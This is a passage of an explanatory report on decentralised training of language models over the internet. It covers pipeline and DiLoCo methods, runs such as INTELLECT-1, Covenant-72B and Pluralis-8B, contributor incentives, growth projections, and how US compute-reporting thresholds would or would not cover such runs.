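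Communication takes up a smaller share of training time in larger models. Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues (2023) attributed this to the "square-cube law" in *SWARM Parallelism*. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n³ operations, but the result contains only n² numbers to send. For a single token, doubling the width of a layer doubles the activations and quadruples the arithmetic, so the machine has twice as long to send each number.

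SWARM, a system by Ryabinin and colleagues, is designed for slow and unreliable machines. Several machines hold the same group of layers, and each sends its results to one of the machines that hold the next group, favouring the faster ones. If a machine drops out, the others take over its work, and machines can move to parts of the pipeline that have too few. The researchers used SWARM to train a language model on cheap cloud GPUs that the provider could reclaim at any time, with network speeds below 200 megabits per second. The model reused the same billion parameters in different layers, and would have had about 13 billion without this sharing.

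SWARM's trainers also needed compression, and activations are harder to compress than gradients. *ResBM* (2026) explains that errors in compressed activations build up from layer to layer, so they do more harm in deeper models. In data parallelism, an error in one replica's gradient doesn't spoil the calculation of another's.

Pluralis Research avoided the build-up by changing the model. It restricts the activations to a small subspace, so a machine can describe a long list of numbers exactly with a much shorter one. Epoch AI puts the reduction at up to 100-fold. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls the compression lossless. The transmission loses no information, but the restriction could limit what a model learns. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* instead describes a model that learns a separate way to compress the activations at each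 boundary.

As a rough example, suppose eight people with one RTX 5090 each split a 10-billion-parameter model across their machines, and the model's activations are 4,096 16-bit numbers per token. A machine in the middle of the pipeline sends activations forward and gradients back, about 131,000 bits per token. At 60 megabits per second, sending the data for a trillion tokens would take about 70 years, while the eight cards would finish the arithmetic in less than four. With 100-fold compression, sending would take about eight months, and the machines could do most of it while computing.

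*Unextractable Protocol Models* describes pipeline training over the internet as "now well established". This is generous, since the paper mentions only one public run with the compression method.

### Reinforcement learning

After pre-training a language model, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and a training step makes the better answers more likely. Most of the computation goes into writing the answers, a task that suits scattered computers much better than pre-training does.

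Each answer is an independent job, like a unit of work in a volunteer project. A machine that generates answers runs only the forward pass, so it stores about 2 bytes per parameter instead of 16. It receives a problem and returns text, and even a 10,000-token answer is only tens of kilobytes. If the machine drops out, the project loses only the answers it was generating.

Writing answers also takes more GPU time than the training step, even though a forward pass involves half as much arithmetic as a backward pass. The chip has to read the model's weights again for every new token, and spends much of its time waiting for them. Writing answers can take up an even larger share of GPU time if developers discard problems on which all the answers score the same, since the model learns nothing from them. According to Epoch AI, the machines writing answers for INTELLECT-2, a model from Prime Intellect,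 used four times as much compute as those training it.

The difficult part is sending out the new weights after each training step. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) compares three arrangements:

- In synchronous training, the same GPUs write answers and then stop to train.
- In one-step asynchronous training, separate GPUs do the two jobs at once, so the answers come from weights that are one step old.
- In two-step asynchronous training, the new weights also take time to cross the internet, so the answers come from weights that are two or more steps old.

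Prime Intellect chose the two-step arrangement, which lets scattered machines keep working while the weights are being sent. Slightly outdated answers are still useful for training, but *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) notes that many forms of training need answers from the current model. These include distillation, in which a model learns from another, usually stronger, model. The paper also notes that INTELLECT-2 and a later system, ECHO-2, limit how old the weights can be but still send the whole model to every machine.

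*AuroraRL* (2026) reduces how much data the trainer sends. Its developers found that a training step changes only about 1 percent of the weights, so the trainer sends just those, through a relay in each region. A 10-billion-parameter model's weights fill 20 GB, which takes about 44 minutes to send at 60 megabits per second. The changed weights would take under half a minute, plus some time to send their positions in the model.

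AuroraRL's trainer still runs on a well-equipped central cluster, so most, but not all, of the work is distributed. Reinforcement learning also has to start from a pre-trained model.

### What many replicas cost

Pre-training on scattered computers becomes less efficient as the number of replicas increases. Part of the reason is drift between the replicas, but *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* (2026) points out that a difference from data parallelism can arise on the first step. Adam rescales each gradient before applying it. Data parallelism averages the gradients before this rescaling, which gives a different result from rescaling eight gradients separately and then averaging them.

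Charles and colleagues measured the drop in efficiency on models of many sizes, with the replicas synchronising every 30 steps. They trained every method on the same number of tokens for a given model size. The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of data parallelism.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
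| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

DiLoCo with a single replica saves no traffic, but it did better than data parallelism because the outer optimiser improves training by itself. The effect of dividing the work is therefore the difference between one replica and eight. For the 550-million-parameter model, eight replicas did about 2 percent worse than one.

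A 2 percent difference in loss corresponds to a substantial difference in compute, because loss falls slowly as models grow. In Charles and colleagues' data, doubling the number of parameters lowered loss by less than 7 percent, and under the Chinchilla rule that doubling takes four times the compute. A 2 percent higher loss is therefore equivalent to cutting compute by a factor of 1.5, which is Epoch AI's figure for the effect of going from one replica to eight.

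Epoch AI then extended this trend to 10,000 replicas. Suppose every eightfold increase in replicas multiplies the compute needed by 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8^4.4, the compute needed would grow by a factor of 1.5^4.4, or about 6. A network of 10,000 replicas would therefore need about six times as much compute as a data centre to train an equally good model.

Epoch AI calls this a naive estimate, and it could be wrong in either direction. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight replicas, so the estimate extrapolates more than a thousandfold beyond their data. They also synchronised every 30 steps, while home connections would require much longer intervals, which increase the drift. However, the penalty was smaller in larger models. The same conversion gives a factor of about 2.2 for their 35-million-parameter model but only 1.3 for their 2.4-billion-parameter model.

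The form of the equation matters even more. Charles and colleagues tried four forms and left open which is right. In the one that best predicted their largest fully tuned model, the penalty grows exponentially with the number of replicas, so at 10,000 replicas it would be far worse than a factor of six.

A batch can also be divided only so finely. A batch of 4 million tokens split among 10,000 replicas would give each replica only 400 tokens per step, less than a page of text. Larger batches help up to a point, and Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates them better than data parallelism does.

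However, if 16 home computers shared each replica of the model in a pipeline, 10,000 computers would hold only 625 replicas, and Epoch AI's rule would give a factor of about 3.5. The pipelines would add losses from compression and waiting.

In the original DiLoCo paper, Douillard and colleagues tried up to 64 replicas, each with its own additional data and computation. Going from 8 replicas to 64 took eight times the compute but lowered the perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. The more recent *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* kept the total data fixed and tested up to 96 replicas. Replacing AdamW with SOAP or SPlus as the inner optimiser reduced the loss of quality relative to data parallelism by up to 6 percent compared with existing methods.

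*SPICE* (2026) tested having each replica send a small part of its parameters to some of the others, instead of averaging across all replicas at once. When each replica of a 134-million-parameter model contacted only four others, going from 8 replicas to 128 raised the loss by 10.3 percent. When each contacted half of the network, the increase was 1.3 percent. But at 128 replicas, that meant sending messages of the same size to 64 others instead of four, or 16 times as much data per replica.

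### Less favourable tests

Researchers at Google and at companies that train models over the internet have produced much of the evidence for these methods. Other researchers have had mixed results. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested DiLoCo for a different purpose, to delay the harm from training on the same text many times. DiLoCo consistently did better than local SGD but did not consistently improve on conventional training.

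*What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) tested DiLoCo in nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's open-source project for training a small chatbot for about $100. The DiLoCo version fell behind in mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final fine-tuning, and switching back to ordinary data parallelism for the later stages did not fix the problem. If this is common, developers who compare only pre-training loss will underestimate how much DiLoCo harms the final model.

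*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that Google's method did not harm later training. Google's models were much larger than nanochat's, and DiLoCo generally does better at larger sizes, which may explain the difference. But Google was testing its own method, on hardware few other researchers could use to check the result.

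## Models trained over the internet, 2020–2026

Researchers and companies have used these methods to train language models over the public internet. The largest finished model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters and took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a hundred times what eight RTX 5090s could do in 100 days. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, so nobody could join with a gaming card. The runs that accepted gaming cards produced much smaller models.

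### Volunteer experiments

In 2020 Max Ryabinin and Anton Gusev proposed Learning@home, a design for training a large network on volunteers' computers. The network was a mixture of experts, with different experts running on different machines, according to Epoch AI. Each volunteer's PC would hold only a few experts, and the others could keep running if that PC went offline. Ryabinin and Gusev tested the design on small networks with simulated delays and failures.

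*Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (Diskin and colleagues, 2021) describes how 40 participants trained a language model for Bengali, many of them using free GPU time from services such as Google Colab. The model came close to much larger multilingual models on two Bengali tests, but it had only about 18 million parameters, about one-eightieth as many as GPT-2. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project admitted only approved contributors.

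### INTELLECT-1, INTELLECT-2 and Consilience

By 2024 companies were organising far bigger runs. Prime Intellect coordinated the training of INTELLECT-1, the 10-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, and decided who could take part. At its largest, the run had 14 participants with eight H100s each. They alternated between training separately for about 38 minutes and synchronising for about 7, so their chips were computing more than four-fifths of the time.

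A server with eight H100s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Owners of such servers could pool them to train INTELLECT-1, but people with home PCs could not join.

In 2025, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 using more than 800 nodes (a node is a machine, or a group of machines that acts as one). It could use so many because the training was reinforcement learning, in which most nodes only generate answers. The company started from QwQ-32B, a finished model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported small improvements on mathematics and programming tests. It returned to centralised training for its next model, INTELLECT-3, which was larger.

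The company Nous Research organised the training of Consilience 40B on its Psyche network, again with approved participants. Lidin and colleagues tested a version trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25 percent. It did worse than INTELLECT-1 on all seven of their tests, despite using nearly five times the compute. Lidin and colleagues describe the run as still in progress, and unfinished models often improve a good deal late in training, so these results are a poor guide to what the method can do.

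### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI announced its 72-billion-parameter model in March 2026. The training run was "permissionless", meaning anyone with the hardware could join without asking. At least 70 participants contributed in total, but the system used the work of at most 20 at a time, and 16.9 on average. With eight B200s each, 20 participants have 160 chips, a small cluster by an AI company's standards.

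Covenant AI had no approval process for participants, so it used a program called a validator to guard against useless or malicious work. The validator ran a little text through the model before and after applying each participant's update, and checked whether the model's error had fallen. An update that helped more on other text than on the text assigned to that participant received a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The system also scaled the updates to similar sizes so that no single one could dominate the average.

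An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, so about three in ten submissions had no effect on the model. Some of this surplus was deliberate, so that spare participants could replace any who dropped out.

Some central coordination remained. Participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare, and the validator decided which updates counted. Templar's *checkpoint one*, a progress report from the network that hosted the run, explains that validators put down a deposit in cryptocurrency. The validator with the largest deposit, or the most trusted one, also keeps the copies of the model that participants need if they join late.

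The system was much faster than INTELLECT-1's. Participants trained for 20 minutes and then synchronised in about 70 seconds, over connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads. Their chips were computing 94.5 percent of the time, although the model was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1.

### How good the models are

Lidin and colleagues used the same software to test models trained over the internet and models trained in data centres. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three of their seven tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a short text. The compute figures follow from the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

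| Model | Where it trained | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B (unfinished) | Internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 (65B) | Data centre | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
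| LLaMA-2-70B | Data centre | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B did better than K2 on three of the seven tests and better than LLaMA-2-70B on two, with less compute than either. This is a good result, but we can learn little from it about how training over the internet affects performance, because the models also learned from different data. Meta released LLaMA-2 in 2023, and Covenant AI could use web text that other researchers had since filtered more carefully. Covenant-72B's training also ended with about 14 billion tokens of selected material, more than a quarter of it instructions, which may have helped with exam questions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled.

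The company then fine-tuned the model as a chatbot, separately from the training run over the internet. The chatbot scored 26.3 percent on MATH, a test of competition problems, compared with 19.1 percent for K2's chatbot. On school-level word problems it scored 63.9 percent, compared with 79.0 percent for K2's.

Epoch AI compared INTELLECT-1 with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a centrally trained model of similar date and compute, and found the two about equally capable. The comparison used test results reported by the models' developers. It suggests that training over the internet reduces quality somewhat, but not greatly.

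All these comparisons are with old or small models. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of an AI research newsletter, judged that a model like Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but might seem old-fashioned to them in 2026.

### Pluralis's runs on smaller cards

Pluralis Research has come closest to training a language model on ordinary people's hardware. It splits the model into a pipeline, so no participant has to hold all of it. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a public run in which more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world trained a model of 7.5 billion parameters. Some connections carried only 80 megabits per second. Machines dropped out so often that a node could sometimes average its work with only a tenth of its peers. The engineers let training continue with slightly mismatched copies rather than repeat every failed exchange.

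A second run, Pluralis-8B, lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues report that nodes from 330 contributors helped train the 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens, using 3.08 × 10²² FLOP. That is about seven times what eight RTX 5090s could do in 100 days, and about half of INTELLECT-1's total.

Pluralis deliberately excluded powerful data-centre chips. Fifty-five percent of the nodes used RTX 4090 or 5090 gaming cards, 23 percent used workstation cards, and 22 percent used the L40S, a data-centre version of one of those workstation cards.

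The computers that held these cards were less ordinary, since each needed at least 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second. Half had more than 500 GB of memory, far more than almost any gaming PC, and half could download at over 700 megabits per second. Many of the cards were therefore probably in rented or professional servers, so the run is weaker evidence about home computers than the list of cards suggests.

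Joining was also harder than the word "permissionless" implies. A gatekeeper program checked each machine and its software, assigned it to a part of the pipeline and admitted no more than 60 contributors at once. Of 612 applicants (counted by internet address), 208 got in, usually after waiting some hours.

Pluralis did much of the work itself. Its machines completed the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps before the public could join. After that, Pluralis ran all of the first and last stages of the pipeline, which had about 30 percent of the system's computing rate, and supplied about a quarter of the machines in each middle stage. Because it had machines in every stage and saved copies of the model to cloud storage every 500 steps, it could presumably have put the whole model together, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever holds the full model.

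The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Per unit of theoretical computing power, that was 63 percent of the speed of an H100 cluster on a model of similar size. Around step 40,000, a large group of contributors left at once, and the model's error rose but recovered within a few thousand steps.

To measure the effect of unreliable machines, the researchers trained a second model of the same design on a dedicated cluster, and its error was slightly lower. However, the second model completed only 27,000 steps, and because it used the same compression, the comparison does not measure any quality lost to compression.

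### Claims to larger models

Some developers claim bigger models than Covenant-72B based on parameter count, without accounting for the amount of training. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz presents a 100-billion-parameter model from his company, Macrocosmos. It was trained on only 1.1 billion tokens, which took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used for Covenant-72B. Eight RTX 5090s could do that much arithmetic in about 15 days, though they lack the memory to hold the model.

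Cruz calls Orion-100B a test of whether the system works. The company divided the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of it on 48 rented A100s, an older data-centre chip, in five American data centres. Training was about 65 percent as fast as it would have been with all the chips in one place. But the company rented every chip itself and let nobody else join. It had opened an earlier 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, but overload and deliberate attacks brought the system down almost immediately.

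In a press release, 0G Labs (2026) claimed the record with a 107-billion-parameter model that it says it trained with China Mobile in July 2025. It also said it was retraining the model in public and would release the result. On its website, 0G describes its project as a training framework and Covenant-72B as a working model that people can download, which makes its claim to the record rather weak.

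BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that the network that produced Covenant-72B planned to train a trillion-parameter model after a governance crisis. Under the Chinchilla rule, a trillion-parameter model that used all its parameters for every token would need 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 250 times Covenant-72B's total. A mixture of experts would need less. No completed run larger than Covenant-72B seems to have appeared by October 2026.

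| Pre-training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Hardware | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 at once | 8 H100s each | Approved contributors |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | — | — | Approved contributors |
| Pluralis's first public run | 7.5 billion | — | — | Over 1,700 GPUs | Consumer-grade cards | The public |
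| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 at once, at least 70 in all | At least 8 B200s each | Anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | About 60 at once, 330 nodes in all | Gaming and workstation cards, L40S | Anyone who met the requirements, after a queue |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 GPUs | Rented A100s | Nobody outside the company |

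Training over the internet has so far widened access mainly for people who own or can rent data-centre servers. Owners of one or two good GPUs can now help to pre-train a model of about 8 billion parameters, which few of them could do alone, but a company designs and supervises the run.

### Why owners would contribute

Covenant-72B's participants received cryptocurrency from Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI-related work. They needed a substantial reward because the hardware was expensive. Cruz estimates that renting eight B200s cost about $50 an hour in mid-2026. Based on the amount of text each participant processed per round, the work that went into the model would have cost roughly $1.6 million at that price. The rejected work would have cost several hundred thousand dollars more.

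Cruz concludes that almost no one could join such a run, even if its rules allowed anyone to. *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), a paper on the system behind Orion-100B, makes the same objection to runs that require eight H100s. A machine for training Orion-100B cost only $1.25 an hour. Cruz has an interest in the comparison because his company competes with Covenant AI, but the difference in price is real.

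For the owner of a single gaming card, the income may not cover the electricity. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* puts the electricity for an RTX 4090 running day and night at $40 to $50 a month. Salad, which rents out people's cards, charges customers as little as $0.02 an hour, or about $14 a month, and keeps part of that. These services run finished models instead of training new ones. Training would also occupy the owner's internet connection, so it would have to pay owners at least as much.

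Salad nevertheless has more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day, so some owners find renting them out worthwhile. They may have cheap electricity, or get jobs that pay more than the lowest price suggests.

Payment in cryptocurrency can attract a lot of hardware, but it rewards whatever the network's software can measure. Tom's Hardware mentions a preprint about Pearl, a blockchain whose promoters said it would turn cryptocurrency mining into useful AI work. According to the preprint, the equivalent of 320,000 RTX 3090 gaming cards multiplied random matrices and did no useful AI computation. At 32-bit precision, that many cards peak at about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, more than four times the highest figure for Folding@home. If the preprint is right, owners will contribute on this scale when the pay is good enough. But multiplying random matrices needs no cooperation between machines and is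 much easier to check than a training update.

Pluralis hopes to pay contributors with a share in the model. It has designed a method to stop any participant from extracting the full weights, so that people would have to use the model through the network and contributors could earn money from that use. The plan depends on training a model that people would pay for, which will be difficult while companies give away better ones. Contributors may also have motives other than money. Pluralis-8B had a public ranking of contributors, as BOINC projects do, and about three times as many people tried to join as got in.

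Microsoft has described a similar system, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train*. It would divide training into small tasks, run them on idle gaming PCs and reward the owners with credits or money. Microsoft has announced no product or rate of pay. A company with its reach could recruit many more PCs than a start-up, but memory and bandwidth would still limit the training.

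### How fast the runs are growing

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that it grew about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for frontier models, and calculates that internet runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued.

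With these rates, the gap shrinks by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year. Closing a 1,000-fold gap would take:

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 5.0 years

A gap that takes five and a half years to close would be about 2,000-fold, so Epoch AI may have rounded the gap down. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. The gap measured from the bottom of Epoch AI's range would be about 10,000-fold and take 6.6 years to close.

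The growth rate matters more. A 600,000-fold increase takes about four and a half years at 20-fold a year. If the increase took five years, the rate was only 14-fold a year, and the internet runs would need 6.6 years to close even the 1,000-fold gap. The early runs were also tiny. A 600,000th of Covenant-72B's compute is about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than the upper estimate for AlexNet, and a run of that size is much easier to scale up than one that already costs over a million dollars.

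Growth in 2026 has been slower than the projected 20-fold a year. At that rate, starting from March, when Covenant AI announced its model, the record would have reached about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by October. Seven months is too short to show that the trend has ended, since a single large run could bring the record back to it.

### Where the computing power could come from

Epoch AI thinks bandwidth will probably not stop larger training runs. It doubts that the organisers can gather enough hardware, and uses three comparisons to estimate how much they might gather.

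Folding@home runs on computing power donated by volunteers. At its announced peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4's training compute. The corrected peak of about 0.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s would give about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only nine times the training compute of Covenant-72B. Both calculations assume that volunteers would participate at the level they did during the pandemic for all 100 days and that their machines would never wait for data. But gaming cards are much faster now than in 2020, so the same number of volunteers could do more.

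Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them. Epoch AI values Bitcoin's mining equipment and buildings at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's own machines could not train AI models, because their chips can only make the guesses that mining requires. The comparison also assumes that investors would find AI training as profitable as mining. Much of the mining equipment belongs to companies with large industrial sites, so a training network that grew in the same way might end up as a group of medium-sized data centres with few home PCs.

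The largest potential source is the world's stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI put at 15.7 million H100-equivalents. Amazon's New Carlisle site, one of the largest at the time, had about 300,000, or less than 2 percent. A network that borrowed 2 percent of the world's chips could match the site's computing rate. If training across 10,000 replicas needs six times as much compute, as Epoch AI roughly estimates, the network would need about 11 percent. Some chips are idle at any moment, but nobody knows how many, and most belong to large companies that can use them for their own experiments or rent them to customers. Epoch AI thinks training projects could obtain only a fraction of the stock.

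Based on Folding@home and Bitcoin, Epoch AI concludes that the networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. It expects this to allow rapid growth for three to six more years. But if compute grows 20-fold a year, it will increase 50-fold in only 1.3 years and 5,000-fold in 2.8 years. Three to six years matches growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which the gap is closing.

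The shorter times strengthen Epoch AI's conclusion that training runs over the internet will not catch up with frontier runs this decade. If internet runs grew 50-fold in 1.3 years, frontier runs would grow about 8-fold, and the 1,000-fold gap would still be about 160-fold. With Bitcoin's level of investment, the gap would shrink to about 20-fold. After that, internet runs could grow only as fast as their organisers found new hardware, and the gap would widen again if frontier runs kept growing 5-fold a year. Frontier companies have little reason to join a network, because they can afford data centres that train models more efficiently.

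## Rules that count computing power, 2022–2026

Companies still train frontier models in large data centres, and since 2022 several governments have written rules that rely on this to some degree. The United States restricted exports of fast AI chips and, for a little over a year, also required companies to report large models and large clusters. The European Union, California and New York have set compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. All of these thresholds are far above what someone with eight gaming cards could reach at home. Whether a rule covers a training run spread over many sites depends on whether it counts the machines in one place or the arithmetic that went into the model.

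### Why governments turned to hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made a detailed case for compute governance, which is government oversight of AI through the hardware used to build and run it. Its 19 authors worked at OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and not all of them agreed with every claim. They noted that two of the inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are information that people can copy easily, while chips are physical objects. They argued that computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern.

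A large training run is detectable because it needs a lot of hardware and electricity. Amazon announced a supercomputer with 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting cooling, storage and networking. Only about 140 data centres in the world were above 100 megawatts in 2023. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector who found it would still not know what it was computing.

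Computing power is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Even a hacker who takes over a cluster loses it once the owner notices. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the American government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm.

Computing power is also roughly quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one calculates and exchanges data, but speed ratings can be inaccurate. The Commerce Department used MTOPS ratings for 15 years, and they could be wrong by a factor of two. Sastry and colleagues distinguish hardware speed from the compute used to train a model.

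Finally, a few companies dominate the supply chain for AI chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. The parts of a Beowulf cluster, by contrast, came from factories all over the world.

Gaming cards have some of these properties. TSMC makes Nvidia's gaming chips too, so their supply is just as concentrated, and their speeds are public. But one card uses less power than a kettle, and nobody outside the house can tell whether it is training a model or running a game.

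Hardware also attracted interest because computing power seemed to matter so much. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) observe in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that the most notable AI systems tended to be those trained with the most compute. A government could use hardware to see who is developing AI, direct resources towards some projects and away from others, or enforce rules.

### Limits that the advocates stated

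Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a fixed threshold covers less of what matters as algorithms and chips improve. They answered that the most capable models would still need the most compute, as long as larger runs kept producing better models. This answer works if the danger comes from whichever model is the most advanced, but not if a particular ability is dangerous no matter how many better models exist.

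Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Small changes to a finished model can also matter. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

Sastry and colleagues also saw no fundamental obstacle to training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, in one cluster or spread widely, although in February 2024 they described massively decentralised training as "currently technically infeasible". INTELLECT-1 made that description out of date for 10-billion-parameter models later that year, but the description is still true of frontier models.

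They nevertheless advised governments to leave consumer hardware alone as far as possible. Rules for home computers would intrude on many people's privacy, whereas data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They accepted that some risky abilities would become possible on unregulated hardware, and that society would then have to use the larger, regulated computers to prepare defences.

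### The executive order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). The order directed the Commerce Department to collect information in three ways. It did not require anyone to ask permission before training a model.

Companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe their training plans, their protection against theft, who held the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. The threshold was 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA.

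A run of 10²⁶ operations costs far more than any hobbyist could afford. Sastry and colleagues put the cost at no less than $100 million on rented machines, but the inputs they list give that price for a run of 2 × 10²⁵ operations, their figure for GPT-4, and about $520 million for 10²⁶. The biological threshold was much lower, at 10²³ operations. About 180 RTX 5090s could do that many in 100 days, and Covenant-72B used nearly five times as many. AlphaFold 2 would still have been below the threshold.

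Second, the owners of large clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had. This duty applied to individuals and organisations of every kind, while the model duty applied only to companies. A cluster had to meet three conditions:

- It was "a set of machines physically co-located in a single datacenter". Two halves of a cluster in different cities would not have counted together.
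- The machines were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s". "Transitively" means that two machines could be connected through others. This speed is about 1,700 times that of a typical home upload connection.
- It had "a theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second at 16-bit precision takes about 101,000 H100s, which would draw nearly 130 megawatts by Sastry and colleagues' figures. Amazon's 20,000 H100s had only a fifth of the required capacity. The Colossus cluster of March 2025, with 200,000 chips, would have qualified easily. With RTX 5090s, it would have taken about 480,000 cards in one data centre.

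Third, the order directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. Until the department chose its own criteria, a model counted as large only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and was trained on a cluster meeting all three conditions. A foreign customer could therefore have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations on several smaller clusters without meeting this definition.

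### From the cluster threshold to the model threshold

The order's two main thresholds fit together fairly well. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster that just qualified would reach the model threshold in:

10²⁶ ÷ (10²⁰ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

A company with a cluster of this size could therefore train a reportable model in a month. The government would learn about the company's capacity from the cluster report, even if the company had not yet announced a model.

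But a smaller cluster could also pass the model threshold if it ran for longer. A company with about 29,000 H100s, or 2.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, would need 100 days. It would have to report the model but not the cluster. The duty to report models therefore covered runs that the duty to report clusters missed, provided that the company complied.

### The reporting rule that was never finished

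The Bureau of Industry and Security carried out the order for the Commerce Department. In January 2024 it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned to do in the next six months. A company that fell below the thresholds would have to keep reporting until it had confirmed seven times that nothing had changed.

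Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* notes that the proposed rule would apply to "covered U.S. persons", who would also have to answer the bureau's questions.

According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the bureau kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. Modern training clusters exceed both the old and new network limits, so few would have dropped out of the definition. Akin Gump does not mention a requirement that a cluster be at a single site. Without one, a company's linked data centres might have counted as one cluster, since dedicated fibre can be far faster than 300 gigabits per second. Home computers would have stayed outside the definition, however many took part.

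The bureau had not finalised the rule by mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks the order at least proved that such reporting is practical. The evidence for this is thin, because the bureau had surveyed companies only once, all of them already known to it, and nobody had tested whether it could find a company that did not report.

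### Europe, California and New York

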